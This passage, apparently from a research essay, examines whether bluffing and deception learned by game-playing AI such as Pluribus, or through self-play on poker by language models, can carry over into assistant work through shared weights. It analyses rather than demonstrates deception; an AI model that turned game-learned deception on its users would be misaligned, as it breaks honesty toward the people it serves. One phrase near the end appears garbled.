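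The history of Pluribus partly supports them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm's company Strategic Machine applies technology from his laboratory to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and his other company, Strategy Robot, applies it to defence and intelligence. Both hold exclusive licences to work that his laboratory did over 16 years, and Pluribus incorporates large parts of that work. The team also wrote new code for poker. Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* reports that this code will not be used for defence, but that the parties may put it to any other use. DeepMind (2019) also thought AlphaStar's methods could apply to "many other domains", while Vinyals and colleagues more cautiously called them applicable "in principle".

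Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code because people play poker commercially and they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. Their concern was about poker, the only setting in which the strategy works. They published pseudocode for the main components, so other researchers can rebuild the method without Pluribus's strategy table.

Starace and colleagues make a broader version of the objection. They reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that some of the algorithms shared training methods and objectives with higher-stakes uses. For example, persuasion systems for in-game economies have features in common with financial fraud. Seven of the papers did not formally define deception, which makes it harder to judge how much the algorithms have in common with those uses.

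These are good reasons to pay attention to research on narrow agents, but in each case people transfer the knowledge from one system to another. Noam Brown worked on Pluribus and later on CICERO, and he could apply what he knew about search and self-play to a new game, while Pluribus's strategy table could not be used outside poker. As with the supplier's chairs, a company that wanted a bluffing negotiator would have to train a new strategy, and if the result deceived people, we should look for the cause in the company's choice of reward.

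If poker training made a chatbot dishonest, its maker might be surprised, having wanted only a better reasoner or card player. Oversight of research and products is a sensible response to people reusing methods, but it would do little to detect an unintended change in a chatbot. Both problems arise when researchers apply self-play to language models, as *SPIRAL* did with Kuhn poker. Self-play, whose effects were limited to game play in narrow agents, then changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

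### The premise restated

After these cases, the fourth premise should read:

Unless someone recreates it there, deception learned in a game can spread to assistant work only if the model that learned it, or a model trained on that model's output, also does assistant work.

The condition uses "do" instead of "learn" because a model sold for one game may still answer players' ordinary questions. It applies whatever the order of training, though the order may greatly affect how much harm follows. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since shared weights allow a reward for bluffing to affect honesty but don't guarantee that it will. It covers only deception learned in games, so it doesn't rule out deception learned from a reward given for CORRECT.

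A developer can avoid meeting the condition by keeping a separate copy of the model for games and never using that copy, or its output, for anything else. But the assistant would then gain nothing from the games, because any improvement in its mathematics would reach it by the same route as any dishonesty.
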